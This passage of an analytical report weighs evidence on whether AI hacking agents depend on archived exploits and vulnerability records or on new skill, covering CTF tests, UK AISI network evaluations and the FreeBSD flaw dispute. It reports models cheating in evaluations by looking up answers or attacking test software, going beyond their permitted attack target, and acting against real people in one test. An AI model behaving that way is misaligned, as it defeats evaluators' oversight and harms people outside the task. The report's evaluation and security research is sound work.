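Benkraouda and colleagues therefore also changed the puzzles' names or reworded their descriptions, without changing the task. They gave each of three models altered versions of the puzzles it had already solved. The table shows how many the models solved again.

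| Model | picoCTF, new name | picoCTF, new wording | NYU, new name | NYU, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

The agents still solved most of the puzzles they had solved before, which suggests that they did not depend on recognising a puzzle by its name or description. Solves fell most on the NYU puzzles, where the models recalled almost no flags, and barely changed on picoCTF, where they recalled some. This differs from the pattern expected if the agents had relied on remembered flags.

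Chance probably explains part of the NYU decline. The researchers ran each model only once per puzzle and retested only its successes. Some of those successes will have been lucky, so an agent would fail a few puzzles on a second attempt even if nothing changed, especially hard ones that it solves only some of the time. The study had no control group of unaltered puzzles to measure this effect. The numbers are also small. Codex had originally solved only about 17 of the NYU puzzles, so one more failure lowers its survival rate by about six points.

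The surviving solves are also less conclusive because the program itself stayed the same, so a model could recognise distinctive text or code inside it. The test cannot distinguish between transfer and independent skill either.

The study also recorded what agents did between receiving a puzzle and submitting a flag. On the NYU puzzles, agents recognised the program's central method in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones, so success was associated with analysis. On picoCTF, only 6% of successful runs included the usual step of converting the program into a readable form. Agents may have skipped it because they remembered the answers, or because many of these puzzles are easy or come with source code.

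The newer models also did much better on the NYU puzzles than the models in CTFusion. Opus 4.7 solved 48% of the reverse-engineering puzzles in a single attempt. In CTFusion, the same agent running older models solved 13% to 21% of them, depending on the model, with up to three attempts. The two sets of puzzles were not identical, but both studies set a limit of about $3 per attempt. The models recalled almost no flags from this benchmark, so remembered flags can explain very little of the improvement.

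### Results on unpublished tasks

By late 2026, the best agents could do far more than solve old puzzles. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on its own CTF tasks and on simulated company networks. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI.

A simulated network is a harder test because the agent has to connect many steps across several machines. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The network is small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to it. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a network that no earlier model had completed.

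The hardest network so far is "Zero Energy", which has stronger security controls than earlier networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that its designers had planted a route for the agent to find in the earlier networks, but did not do so in this one. They worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

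| Network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The successful runs were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and used $168 of model time, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and $429. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to place both models in its "Critical" category for hacking ability.

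A real attack would be harder than the test in some respects. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was defending the network. An error in the set-up also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Other evidence comes from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. In its FrontierCyber tasks, agents try to find zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite". On separate tasks that require a complete attack, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

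### How much lookup could explain

AISI's results need the same scrutiny as the CTF benchmarks, because AISI normally gave agents internet access in its earlier hacking tests. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor checked test runs for actions that broke the rules or went beyond the task. All the models attempted such actions in some runs, and searching the internet for solutions was a common method.

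The monitor detected cheating or attempted cheating in 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview, the lowest rate, and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, the highest, with 475 runs per model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These figures include misconduct unrelated to looking up answers, such as attacks on the testing software, and the monitor may have missed some cases.

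Before publishing a capability score, AISI staff read the run records by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated it. To their knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results they have reported. Looking up answers on the web is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 73% score on expert CTF tasks. Hand review is less good at detecting recall, because an agent that remembers a method can take the same steps as one that worked it out.

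Lookup is an even weaker explanation for the Zero Energy results. AISI built the network itself, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it, so no earlier player could have published a walkthrough. AISI had also tightened its controls on internet access before it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it did so after agents in an earlier test took action against real people. The tighter controls may still have allowed some access, and an agent could have looked up general techniques or a program's manual. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which is recent enough to have learned from much of the same public material, failed every attempt, so public information was evidently not enough without a more capable model to use it.

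The newest models may also be less inclined to take forbidden shortcuts. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test is only indirect evidence about whether agents look up answers, since they can do that without attacking anything.

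A model may still have learned from the archives even if no one published a solution to its task. The models in Zero Energy used known tools, but they also tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools as needed, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI did not compare them with a model trained without the hacking material, so its results do not show how much of this ability came from old exploits and write-ups.

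The same uncertainty applies to the zero-days in FrontierCyber. Researchers can disagree about how original a discovery is even when the flaw is new, as they have about a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.

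## Case reports of AI finding flaws in old code

The FreeBSD flaw is one of three that Anthropic used to introduce Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it gave the model to a limited group of partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD. OpenBSD and FreeBSD are operating systems common on servers and network equipment, and FFmpeg processes video for many online services. People and automated tools had missed all three flaws in years of review.

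### The Mythos Preview finds

Agents running on Mythos Preview searched the source code of each program in containers without internet access.

| Program | Age of the flaw | Search effort | Cost | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | about 1,000 runs | under $20,000 | crash a machine over the network |
| FFmpeg | 16 years | several hundred runs | about $10,000 | crash the program, and probably little more |
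| FreeBSD | 17 years | several hours | not published | take full control of a server |

The costs cover whole searches, which also produced several dozen other findings in OpenBSD and several other vulnerabilities in FFmpeg. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed.

All three programs are still in use, and their developers give away the source code, so Anthropic did not need an archive to get it. A flaw's age is only how long people overlooked it. A model could find a 27-year-old flaw with knowledge from last year's textbooks, and old advisories could also help it find recent flaws. These finds do not by themselves show that an archive helped the model.

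The containers had no internet access, so archived material could have helped the agents only through the model's training or as part of the source code. Carlini and colleagues argue that these flaws cannot have been in the training data, so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine". Finding a zero-day is evidence against recall of a published answer, but not against transfer from other flaws. In the same report, they attribute language models' success partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" and note that most human experts also reuse known types of attack.

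In a test at Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. In a few cases it referred to published exploit walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues doubt that prior knowledge explains the exploits they describe in detail, because the model wrote equally sophisticated ones for zero-days. This suggests that the model does not need a walkthrough of the particular flaw, though it may have learned the techniques from walkthroughs of other flaws.

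An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, used old records more directly. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* quotes the announcement, which lists studying past fixes to find similar bugs as one of the model's methods. Source code archives preserve this kind of change history, though here it presumably came from the projects themselves. Anthropic did not report how many of the vulnerabilities the model would have found without studying past fixes.

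A comparison of the two models suggests that Opus 4.6 was not limited by its access to old material. Anthropic had both models try to exploit the same set of Firefox vulnerabilities, which Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox. Both models had probably trained on much the same public writing about exploits, and Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's greater success to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Mythos Preview may still have depended on that writing and made better use of it.

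### The FreeBSD flaw and its Kerberos relative

The case report on the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747 comes closest to linking an AI's discovery to a particular old record. Rival Security, a security company, argues that this flaw matches one that MIT fixed in 2007 in its widely used version of Kerberos, a system that lets people and computers prove their identity on a network. Rival Security thinks Mythos Preview probably trained on the fix.

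The two programs share an ancestor. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a blog post hostile to Anthropic, gives this history:

- In 2000, the code that both projects later used existed at the University of Michigan.
- In 2007, MIT fixed the flaw in its own version.
- In 2008, FreeBSD imported the code without the fix.
- On 26 March 2026, FreeBSD published a fix and credited Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, "using Claude".

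The public record of the Kerberos flaw, CVE-2007-3999, supports the match. The entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2007) is dated 5 September 2007. It describes the same general type of mistake in the same authentication component, in a function with almost the same name as the faulty one in FreeBSD. Its summary lists several versions of MIT Kerberos and mentions other programs that use them, but not FreeBSD, which had not yet imported the code.

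If this history is right, the flaw was a zero-day in FreeBSD, but a description of nearly the same mistake in Kerberos had been public for more than 18 years. The argument that a zero-day cannot have been in the training data is therefore weaker here than for the OpenBSD flaw, for which nobody seems to have proposed a similar earlier vulnerability.

The blog post goes further than Rival Security by stating as fact that the model's training data contained the 2007 fix and calling the discovery "just retrieval". It offers no evidence about the training data, and nobody outside Anthropic can check because the company has not published it. The fix may well have been included, since MIT's source code is public and Linux distributors issued their own advisories about the flaw, but a model does not necessarily use everything in its training data.

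The agent also had no internet access, so "retrieval" is the wrong word for what it did. At most, the model remembered the Kerberos fix and noticed that FreeBSD's code had the same problem. That would be a small step, from one copy of a program to another. Even so, FreeBSD's developers, outside researchers and attackers could all have read the 2007 record at any time, and apparently none of them connected it with FreeBSD, or none of them said so. Zacchiroli's team at Software Heritage tries to trace unfixed copies like this one, so the old record could have helped defenders as much as attackers.

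Traces of memory sometimes appear in what a model writes, as when Mythos Preview cited the Linux walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues mention no reference to Kerberos in their account of the FreeBSD discovery. This omission is weak evidence against Rival Security's theory, because a model can use something it learned without naming the source.

A simpler explanation is that the model had learned this type of flaw from thousands of other examples and recognised it in FreeBSD without any memory of Kerberos. Flyingpenguin itself describes the flaw as a textbook one, and programmers have made and documented such mistakes for decades. The two halves of the blog post are therefore in tension, because the easier the flaw is to spot in the code, the less a model needs to remember the 2007 fix. If so, the model would still have relied on published vulnerabilities in general, but not on any one record.

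Carlini later told the blog's author by email that he had built the agents' framework and chosen FreeBSD as the target. Mythos Preview then found the flaw and wrote the exploit without further help. He considered the exploit, not the discovery, the impressive part. The Kerberos record is less relevant to the exploit, since a fix shows where a flaw is but does not supply an attack on a different operating system.

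Once the flaw was public, an older model could exploit it too. According to flyingpenguin, the research group Calif.io used Opus 4.6 to produce two working exploits three days after FreeBSD's announcement, working for about four hours. Carlini and colleagues add that the older model needed human guidance. Calif.io's agent knew which flaw to attack, as did the agents that Fang and colleagues gave a CVE description. The case illustrates how a recent record of the same flaw can help an agent, whereas Rival Security's theory concerns an old record about a related program.

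### What the replications showed the models

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, soon challenged the idea that such discoveries need a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, reported that all eight smaller or cheaper models tested identified the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

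The test gave the models only the faulty function and an explanation of where its input came from, so they did not have to search the rest of the file or hundreds of others. Fort therefore calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the corrected code. Fort tested six models on the corrected function, three times each, and they wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of the 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The models had identified the real mistake in the original function, so their answers were not just guesses. But a security team that relied on most of them would have wasted much of its time on already fixed code.

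In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, tested how much it had helped to show models only the single function. It ran five models eight times each on the whole file, then eight times each on the function alone. With the whole file, only two of the 40 runs gave the right function as the main finding, both by GPT-5.4. In eight more runs, a model named the right function after first proposing a different flaw. With the function alone, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found the problem in every run, and Qwen 3.6 Plus found it in seven of eight. DeepSeek R1's results were mixed.

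After his first test, Fort tested the whole file with a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*, that passes each file to a cheap model and has the model review its own findings several times. Across six models, the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the corrected file. Semgrep had used a plain request, whereas the instructions in AISLE's scanner were tuned to common mistakes of this type. Semgrep and AISLE also tested different models, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the scanner.

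In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both missed the flaw on the first full run. Gemma described a safety check that did not exist in the code, and the other model spotted the flaw but rejected it on review. In repeat tests, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs on the relevant file, and the other model accepted the finding in 11 of 14 reviews. The bigger problem was false alarms. Of the 30 findings that Gemma's first run reported as valid, only one was a real bug, and it was not the one the researcher was looking for. An extra filtering step cut the 30 findings to five.

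*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) is the most systematic comparison. It tested three models on six flaws that Mythos Preview had found, or very probably found, by giving them the files that contained the flaws. The models had no internet access, and their instructions left out CVE numbers, dates and any description of the flaw. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of its attempts, a Claude model in one of three, and Kimi K2 in none. The paper's results label the Claude model Opus 4.7, but its methods list the identifier for Opus 4, a much older model, so the comparison is weak evidence of what recent Claude models can do.

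| Test | What the models saw | How often they identified the FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | faulty function with an explanation | 8 of 8 models |
| Semgrep, single function | faulty function | 31 of 32 runs by four models, mixed results for a fifth |
| Semgrep, whole file | whole file | 2 of 40 runs, counting main findings only |
| Fort, second test | whole file, through a specialised scanner | 13 of 18 runs |
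| David and Gervais | the two files with the flaw | 4 of 9 runs |
| clearbluejar | about 50 files, through the same scanner | neither first run, but most repeat runs on the relevant file |

These tests show that smaller models than Mythos Preview can recognise the flaw once someone or something has narrowed the search. They are much weaker evidence on whether the Kerberos record helped, because the smaller models may also have been trained on the 2007 fix, and a recent enough model could have been trained on FreeBSD's own announcement. Small models tend to retain less from obscure pages, so their success is slight evidence that the mistake is recognisable from the code alone.

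The FreeBSD flaw was also easier for the models than the other Mythos Preview finds. In David and Gervais' experiment, the three models succeeded in only two of their 45 combined attempts at the other five flaws. They never found the OpenBSD flaw or the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg. In Fort's first test, only one of the eight models fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and one other explained part of it. The Kerberos record could explain the difference, since only the FreeBSD flaw has a known published relative. The difference could be explained equally well by the FreeBSD flaw being the simplest, and David and Gervais describe it as the most direct memory error of the six.

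AISLE also ran its scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with a very cheap model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 most promising and reported several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD was still assessing. Another bug, in the same component as the disputed flaw, had a fix from 2017 that was never applied to this code. The scanner reported it without anybody pointing it to the earlier fix. Missed fixes are evidently not rare in old code that several projects share.

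By then AI was finding flaws in FreeBSD regularly. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* reports that the project published eight security advisories in April 2026, and that its release engineering lead, Colin Percival, said AI had found six of the flaws. AISLE found three of those and Anthropic two. The disputed flaw is not among them, since FreeBSD had announced it in March. AI found so many other flaws in the same operating system that an agent would not need to remember a particular Kerberos fix to find one more.

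### How to settle the Kerberos dispute

The decisive test would be to train a second model without the 2007 record, the fix or any copy of them, and have both models examine FreeBSD's code many times. If the second model found the flaw much less often, that would show the Kerberos material had helped the first.

Only Anthropic could run this test on Mythos Preview. A small model would be far cheaper to train twice, and AISLE's results suggest that some small models can find the flaw. The result might not apply to Mythos Preview, which has probably memorized more but relies less on what it memorized.

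Anthropic could also search its training data for the fix and copies of it. If it found none, Rival Security's theory would be almost impossible to defend. Finding any would keep the theory plausible but wouldn't prove it.

Outsiders could disguise the code, as *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did for 20 published flaws in open-source software. The flaws broke rules specific to each application, such as limits on what a user may do. Agents succeeded in 21.25% of attempts when the software's identity was hidden and in 40.83% when it was visible. Visible names can help because a model has memorized the flaw, or only because it has learned how that software normally works. To tell these apart for FreeBSD, researchers would also need to disguise several other flaws of similar difficulty that have no published relative. If the disguise lowered the model's performance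 much more on the FreeBSD flaw than on the others, that would suggest the model had relied on the Kerberos record. The model's training would have to end before FreeBSD's announcement in March 2026, and even then the structure of the code might reveal its origin.

Even if Rival Security were proved right, it would not follow that an archive should have withheld the record. MIT's source code, the CVE list and the Linux distributors' advisories all carried the information, so any one collection would have added almost nothing to an attacker's ability. Hiding all of them would have made it harder for Kerberos users to learn that they needed the fix.

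### Older machines and industrial equipment

The programs in the Mythos Preview report are old, but they have active developers and source code in a common language. In early 2026, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a program less like current software. This was Enhancer, a small utility he wrote in 1986 to add a feature to the BASIC programming language on the Apple II. The model received it in machine language, the raw instructions for the computer's 6502 processor. According to The Register, as quoted on Slashdot, the model translated the instructions back into a readable form, and Russinovich presented the result as evidence that AI can find vulnerabilities in very old systems. He expects both attackers and defenders to use this ability.

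Hardly anybody could gain from attacking Enhancer itself, but the case is interesting because old technical documentation was probably necessary. A processor's designers choose what its instructions mean, and a model could hardly work out those meanings from general reasoning alone. Opus 4.6 must have learned them from manuals, program listings or discussions among hobbyists. But the 6502 was in several of the most popular home computers, and many websites explain it, so the loss of any single manual would make little difference. Russinovich also knew his own program, so he could judge the answer more easily than an owner of undocumented equipment could.

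Hobbyists do the same translation on a much larger scale with old video games. They start from the finished program and reconstruct source code that produces it, which used to take volunteer teams years. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that AI had sped up the work so much that decomp.dev, a site where the hobbyists tracked their projects, announced its closure. Its operators said AI had broken the community side of the hobby. TechSpot explained that the task suits AI agents because a computer can check whether the rebuilt code matches the original.

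The hobbyists want to preserve or adapt games, and their results are not evidence of hacking ability, but they show that a preserved program without source code is now much easier to read than it was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can also reconstruct approximate source code from commercial programs and then find vulnerabilities in them, though they could not publish details because the makers had not yet fixed the flaws. For an archive of finished programs, the ability to work without the original source code matters more than the age of the games. Finding a security flaw is still a separate task, and a computer cannot check every answer against an original as it can when a game is rebuilt.

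AI has also found flaws between 14.5 and 31.5 years old in EPICS, a free control system for particle accelerators, telescopes and similar machines. The oldest had been there longer than the one in OpenBSD. It is unclear how much danger the flaws add, because the designers of EPICS never meant it to resist a determined attacker. When somebody asked the EPICS mailing list in 2015 whether the system had ever had a security audit, a contributor answered that it was completely insecure and quoted its manual: "No attempt has been made to protect against the sophisticated saboteur." Laboratories were supposed to protect the network around it, and an intruder who got past that protection would have little need of a newly discovered flaw.

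Forescout, a company that specialises in the security of connected devices, started from an existing exploit, whereas in the other cases the AI looked for new flaws. Forescout used AI to try to adapt the exploit to a different industrial controller, a device that runs machinery. The attempt took hours and ended with the controller disabled. This is the most direct use of old attack material in any of the case reports. It is also more realistic than looking up an exploit for exactly the same target, since attackers often face equipment that differs from the published example. Disabling a controller could do real damage in a factory, although it is generally easier than taking control of one.

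The Forescout case was a single attempt on one device, so it cannot show how much the existing exploit contributed. The exploit may have saved days of work by showing the AI where to look, or the AI may have spent most of its hours on differences that the exploit did not cover. Peng and colleagues found that agents with stored attack material sometimes did worse than agents without it, because they pursued weaknesses the target did not have.

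### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Companies tend to publish the searches that succeeded. Carlini and colleagues are more open than most, disclosing that several thousand scans of the Linux kernel did not lead to a working attack over the network, and that the model failed to exploit a flaw it had found in software that runs virtual machines. But their report describes only a handful of the thousands of potential vulnerabilities, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them at the time. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of the documents it was withholding. Outsiders can use these later to confirm that the documents existed in April 2026, but they could not yet judge the contents. Independent contractors checked 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. This is good evidence that many of the finds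 were serious, but it does not show how many flaws the model missed.

Companies publish some of their competitors' failures to find flaws. In September 2026 Fort of AISLE announced six more vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and pointed out in the headline that OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. AISLE has a commercial interest in that contrast, just as Anthropic has in its own successes. Readers can also learn little about a model from a clean result unless they know how many flaws there were to find, and earlier tools had already removed many from curl. Its maintainer wrote in daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes before the first Mythos scan.

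An honest report of a single attempt can still mislead. If clearbluejar had stopped after one run, it would have reported that Gemma could not find the FreeBSD flaw, which Gemma then found 17 times in a row. Someone who tried a hundred weak models once each could likewise publish only the one lucky success. David and Gervais therefore want reports of AI discoveries to include the number of attempts, the cost and the false findings. Anthropic's figures for OpenBSD include only some of this information.

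More attempts would give a better estimate of p₁, the success rate with the material, but none of the case reports gives p₀, the rate without it. Forescout could measure p₀ most easily, by running the same AI again without the old exploit. Measuring it for Opus 4.6's examination of Enhancer would require a version of the model trained without material about the 6502, and for Mythos Preview, a version trained without material about vulnerabilities.

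## Measurements and attack reports: how much old material still matters

Old flaws in FreeBSD and OpenBSD matter because people still run those systems. Archived material likewise matters only if it applies to software that is still in use. Even if an old exploit still works, the archive adds nothing when the attacker could have found it in a current public database or used an ordinary hacking tool instead.

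### The age of the vulnerabilities attackers use

Attackers are known to have used only a small part of what the archives record. Known attacks have used about 2% of the vulnerabilities covered by the Exploit Database, and CISA's list of vulnerabilities with known attacks covers less than 0.5% of all CVE records.

Neither figure shows how old the vulnerabilities were when attackers used them. Age can also be measured at either the first attack or the latest one. If a flaw was published and first exploited in 2017 and is still exploited in 2026, its age is zero at the first attack and nine years at the latest, and only the latter age shows that a nine-year-old record can still be useful. CISA's list has one entry per vulnerability, however often attackers exploit it, so even a breakdown by CVE year would not show how much of today's hacking relies on old flaws.

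*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits reached 22 in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Archived records of the same flaws cannot have helped with these zero-day exploits.

Markovic gives no monthly total, so the share of exploits that used known vulnerabilities is unclear. The age of those vulnerabilities is also unclear. Google also complained of a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't", so the number of exploits in circulation is a poor measure of how many of them attackers could use.

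### Copies of old code that never received a fix

There is better evidence on how often old flaws survive in copied code. A fork is a copy of a project that somebody develops separately, and more than 40% of the repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub are forks. If the original project contains a flaw when it is copied, the fork keeps that flaw until its own maintainers copy over the original project's fix. They may not know they need to, because vulnerability databases usually track only the original project and a few well-known forks.

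In *Did You Forkget It?*, Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) searched Software Heritage's archive for such forks. They used the method that co-author Zacchiroli described in his interview, in which a program follows each published flaw and its fix through the linked histories of the archived code. Where two lines of development merged, the program counted the result as fixed if either line already had the fix. The archive stores a shared change only once, so the program could follow a flaw from the original project into forks on many hosting sites.

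The researchers started with 7,162 repositories that had contained known vulnerabilities and found 2.2 million forks that might be affected. They examined 195 cases by hand, each pairing one fork with one vulnerability, and chose popular forks and serious flaws. They judged 135 cases (69%) to be real, and maintainers had confirmed nine of those. In one case, a research tool had split from the emulator QEMU, developed separately for more than a decade, and never adopted a fix from QEMU's developers.

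The 2.2 million figure greatly overstates the number of vulnerable systems, because many forks are personal copies that a programmer made to propose one change and then abandoned, and nobody runs them. The 69% figure can't be applied to the whole 2.2 million, because popular forks differ from abandoned ones. The method can also wrongly flag a fork whose maintainer rewrote a fix by hand, because it searches the fork's history for the original change.

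In another respect the figure is too low, because the method finds only copies that share recorded history with the original. It misses files that a programmer pasted into a new project. FreeBSD's 2008 import of the disputed authentication code may have been such a copy. The study also leaves out flaws in commercial products that reuse open-source code, unless the maker publishes the code.

In this study, the vulnerability database described the flaws and fixes, but only the archive linked the histories of so many projects. Those links help anyone trying to find which of millions of projects are still vulnerable, whether to warn their maintainers or to attack their users. They are much less useful to an attacker with one target, who needs only that project's code and the published fix. Lefeuvre and colleagues used the results to contact maintainers, and their study contains no sign that attackers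 have used the archive in this way.

### Working passwords and keys in a web crawl

Web archives can also preserve passwords and access keys, which let a program or person into an online service. An attacker who finds one needs no exploit, and it keeps working until the owner or the service cancels it. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan by the security company Truffle Security of Common Crawl's December 2024 capture, which held 2.67 billion web pages. The company counted a key or password as live only if the service accepted it.

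It found 11,908 live keys and passwords on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. There were far more pages than keys because many sites repeated the same key. One appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. The most common type was keys for Mailchimp, an email marketing service. Web developers had written nearly 1,500 of these directly into the pages' code, and an attacker could use them to send fraudulent emails or steal customer data.

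The crawl was less than three months old when Truffle Security published its results. Most of the keys were probably still on live web pages, where any visitor could find them. The scan therefore shows that a recent crawl contains working credentials, but not that old captures do. The archive would matter more if an owner had removed a key from the page without cancelling it, but Truffle Security did not count such cases.

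A bulk crawl saves an attacker the effort of visiting billions of pages, though the scan took 20 powerful servers and a purpose-built system. Truffle Security used its own open-source scanner, which recognises the format of a key and checks whether the key works, and no AI agent was involved. Either a person or an agent could run such a scanner.

Leon raised a different concern about AI, that a model trained on millions of pages with keys in their code may write similarly insecure code. A model might also memorise a key that appears tens of thousands of times, but Leon did not report testing whether any model could reproduce one.

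Cancelling a key makes every copy useless, including those in archives that nobody has thought to search. Truffle Security could not easily contact 12,000 website owners, so it helped the most affected services cancel or replace several thousand keys. Leon argued that Common Crawl should not have to remove keys from its data.

### What people ask hacking agents about

The Spanish company Alias Robotics makes CAI, an open-source hacking agent framework, and receives a log of every session unless the user turns this off. Its paper *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) gives figures on what users discuss with the agent. It covers 230,935 sessions from March 2025 to May 2026 and about 26 million user prompts.

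The prompts mention 4,532 different CVE numbers. Seven of the ten most mentioned date from before 2025, and those seven account for 86% of the top ten's mentions. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that old infrastructure, rather than the pursuit of zero-days, drives the most prominent activity. He treats the counts as evidence of which weaknesses users "actually weaponise".

The comparison with zero-days does not work, because an unpublished vulnerability normally has no CVE number for users to mention. The users are evidently still interested in old flaws, but neither this comparison nor the age of the top ten shows that they prefer them. At the end of 2025, roughly five in six CVE records were from before that year, so ten records drawn at random would probably have included about eight old ones. Older vulnerabilities also had the full 14 months to collect mentions, while one of the newer ones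 dates from 2026.

A mention of a vulnerability is not necessarily an attack, since the user may be asking what it is, checking whether a fix worked, or practising on a deliberately vulnerable machine. The dataset mixes contests, training exercises, paid security tests and work on live systems. Its prompts contain the phrase "CTF challenge" 2.7 million times, although CTF and training sites account for only about 0.7% of the web addresses that Mayoral-Vilches could classify. The count of mentions also includes failed attempts.

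Repetition also distorts the counts. The average session has 113 prompts, and an agent's user may repeat the same background information in each. The most frequently mentioned vulnerability first appeared in the logs in November 2025 and has 47,904 mentions, about 40% of the top ten's total. About 420 sessions of average length, out of more than 230,000, could produce that count if every prompt named the vulnerability. Such repetition does occur in the dataset, where one secret access key appears 1,023 times in only three sessions.

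Five of the top ten first appeared within four weeks in early 2026, and all five concern add-on packages for the programming language JavaScript. A few users may have pasted in reports from a tool that checks software for outdated packages. If so, the mentions reflect what the tool found, and the users may have wanted to update the packages.

Some sessions look criminal. Mayoral-Vilches describes one in which the prompts refer to stolen access keys and to keeping access after a security test has ended. He classifies 20% of prompts as showing explicit attacker intent and 4% as defensive, but he uses simple rules that cannot determine whether a system's owner gave permission. The users are also an unusual group, since a careful criminal would probably turn off the logging or choose another tool.

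The counts show continuing demand for information about old flaws, but they give no reason to think users needed a historical archive to get it. A user who types a CVE number already knows which record is relevant, and the CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database provide the description for free. The counts also do not show whether the agent then fetched an exploit from a collection, recalled one from training or wrote its own.

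### The British warning about familiar weaknesses

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a blog post of 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that attackers are using AI agents to exploit long-known kinds of weakness. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its judgement that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

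The NCSC's examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected API, an interface through which programs exchange data. Either might have gone unnoticed for years, and an agent can now find it in minutes. These are mistakes in one organisation's own systems, so a CVE record or stored exploit would normally not describe them. The attacker finds them by examining the target. A forgotten key might also survive in a web crawl, but the NCSC did not suggest that attackers had looked there.

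The agency also said that the agents' tools "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. It still credited the agents with an uplift, because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. This uplift comes from having an agent rather than from giving it archived material.

Many of the agent frameworks are themselves public. Security staff built them to test their own organisations' defences, and criminals and state-backed groups have since adopted them. In Peng and colleagues' test, CyberStrikeAI, one of those Markovic lists, did no worse without its knowledge base. Attackers may run a different version or a stronger model, but the result gives no reason to assume that the framework's danger comes from its knowledge base.

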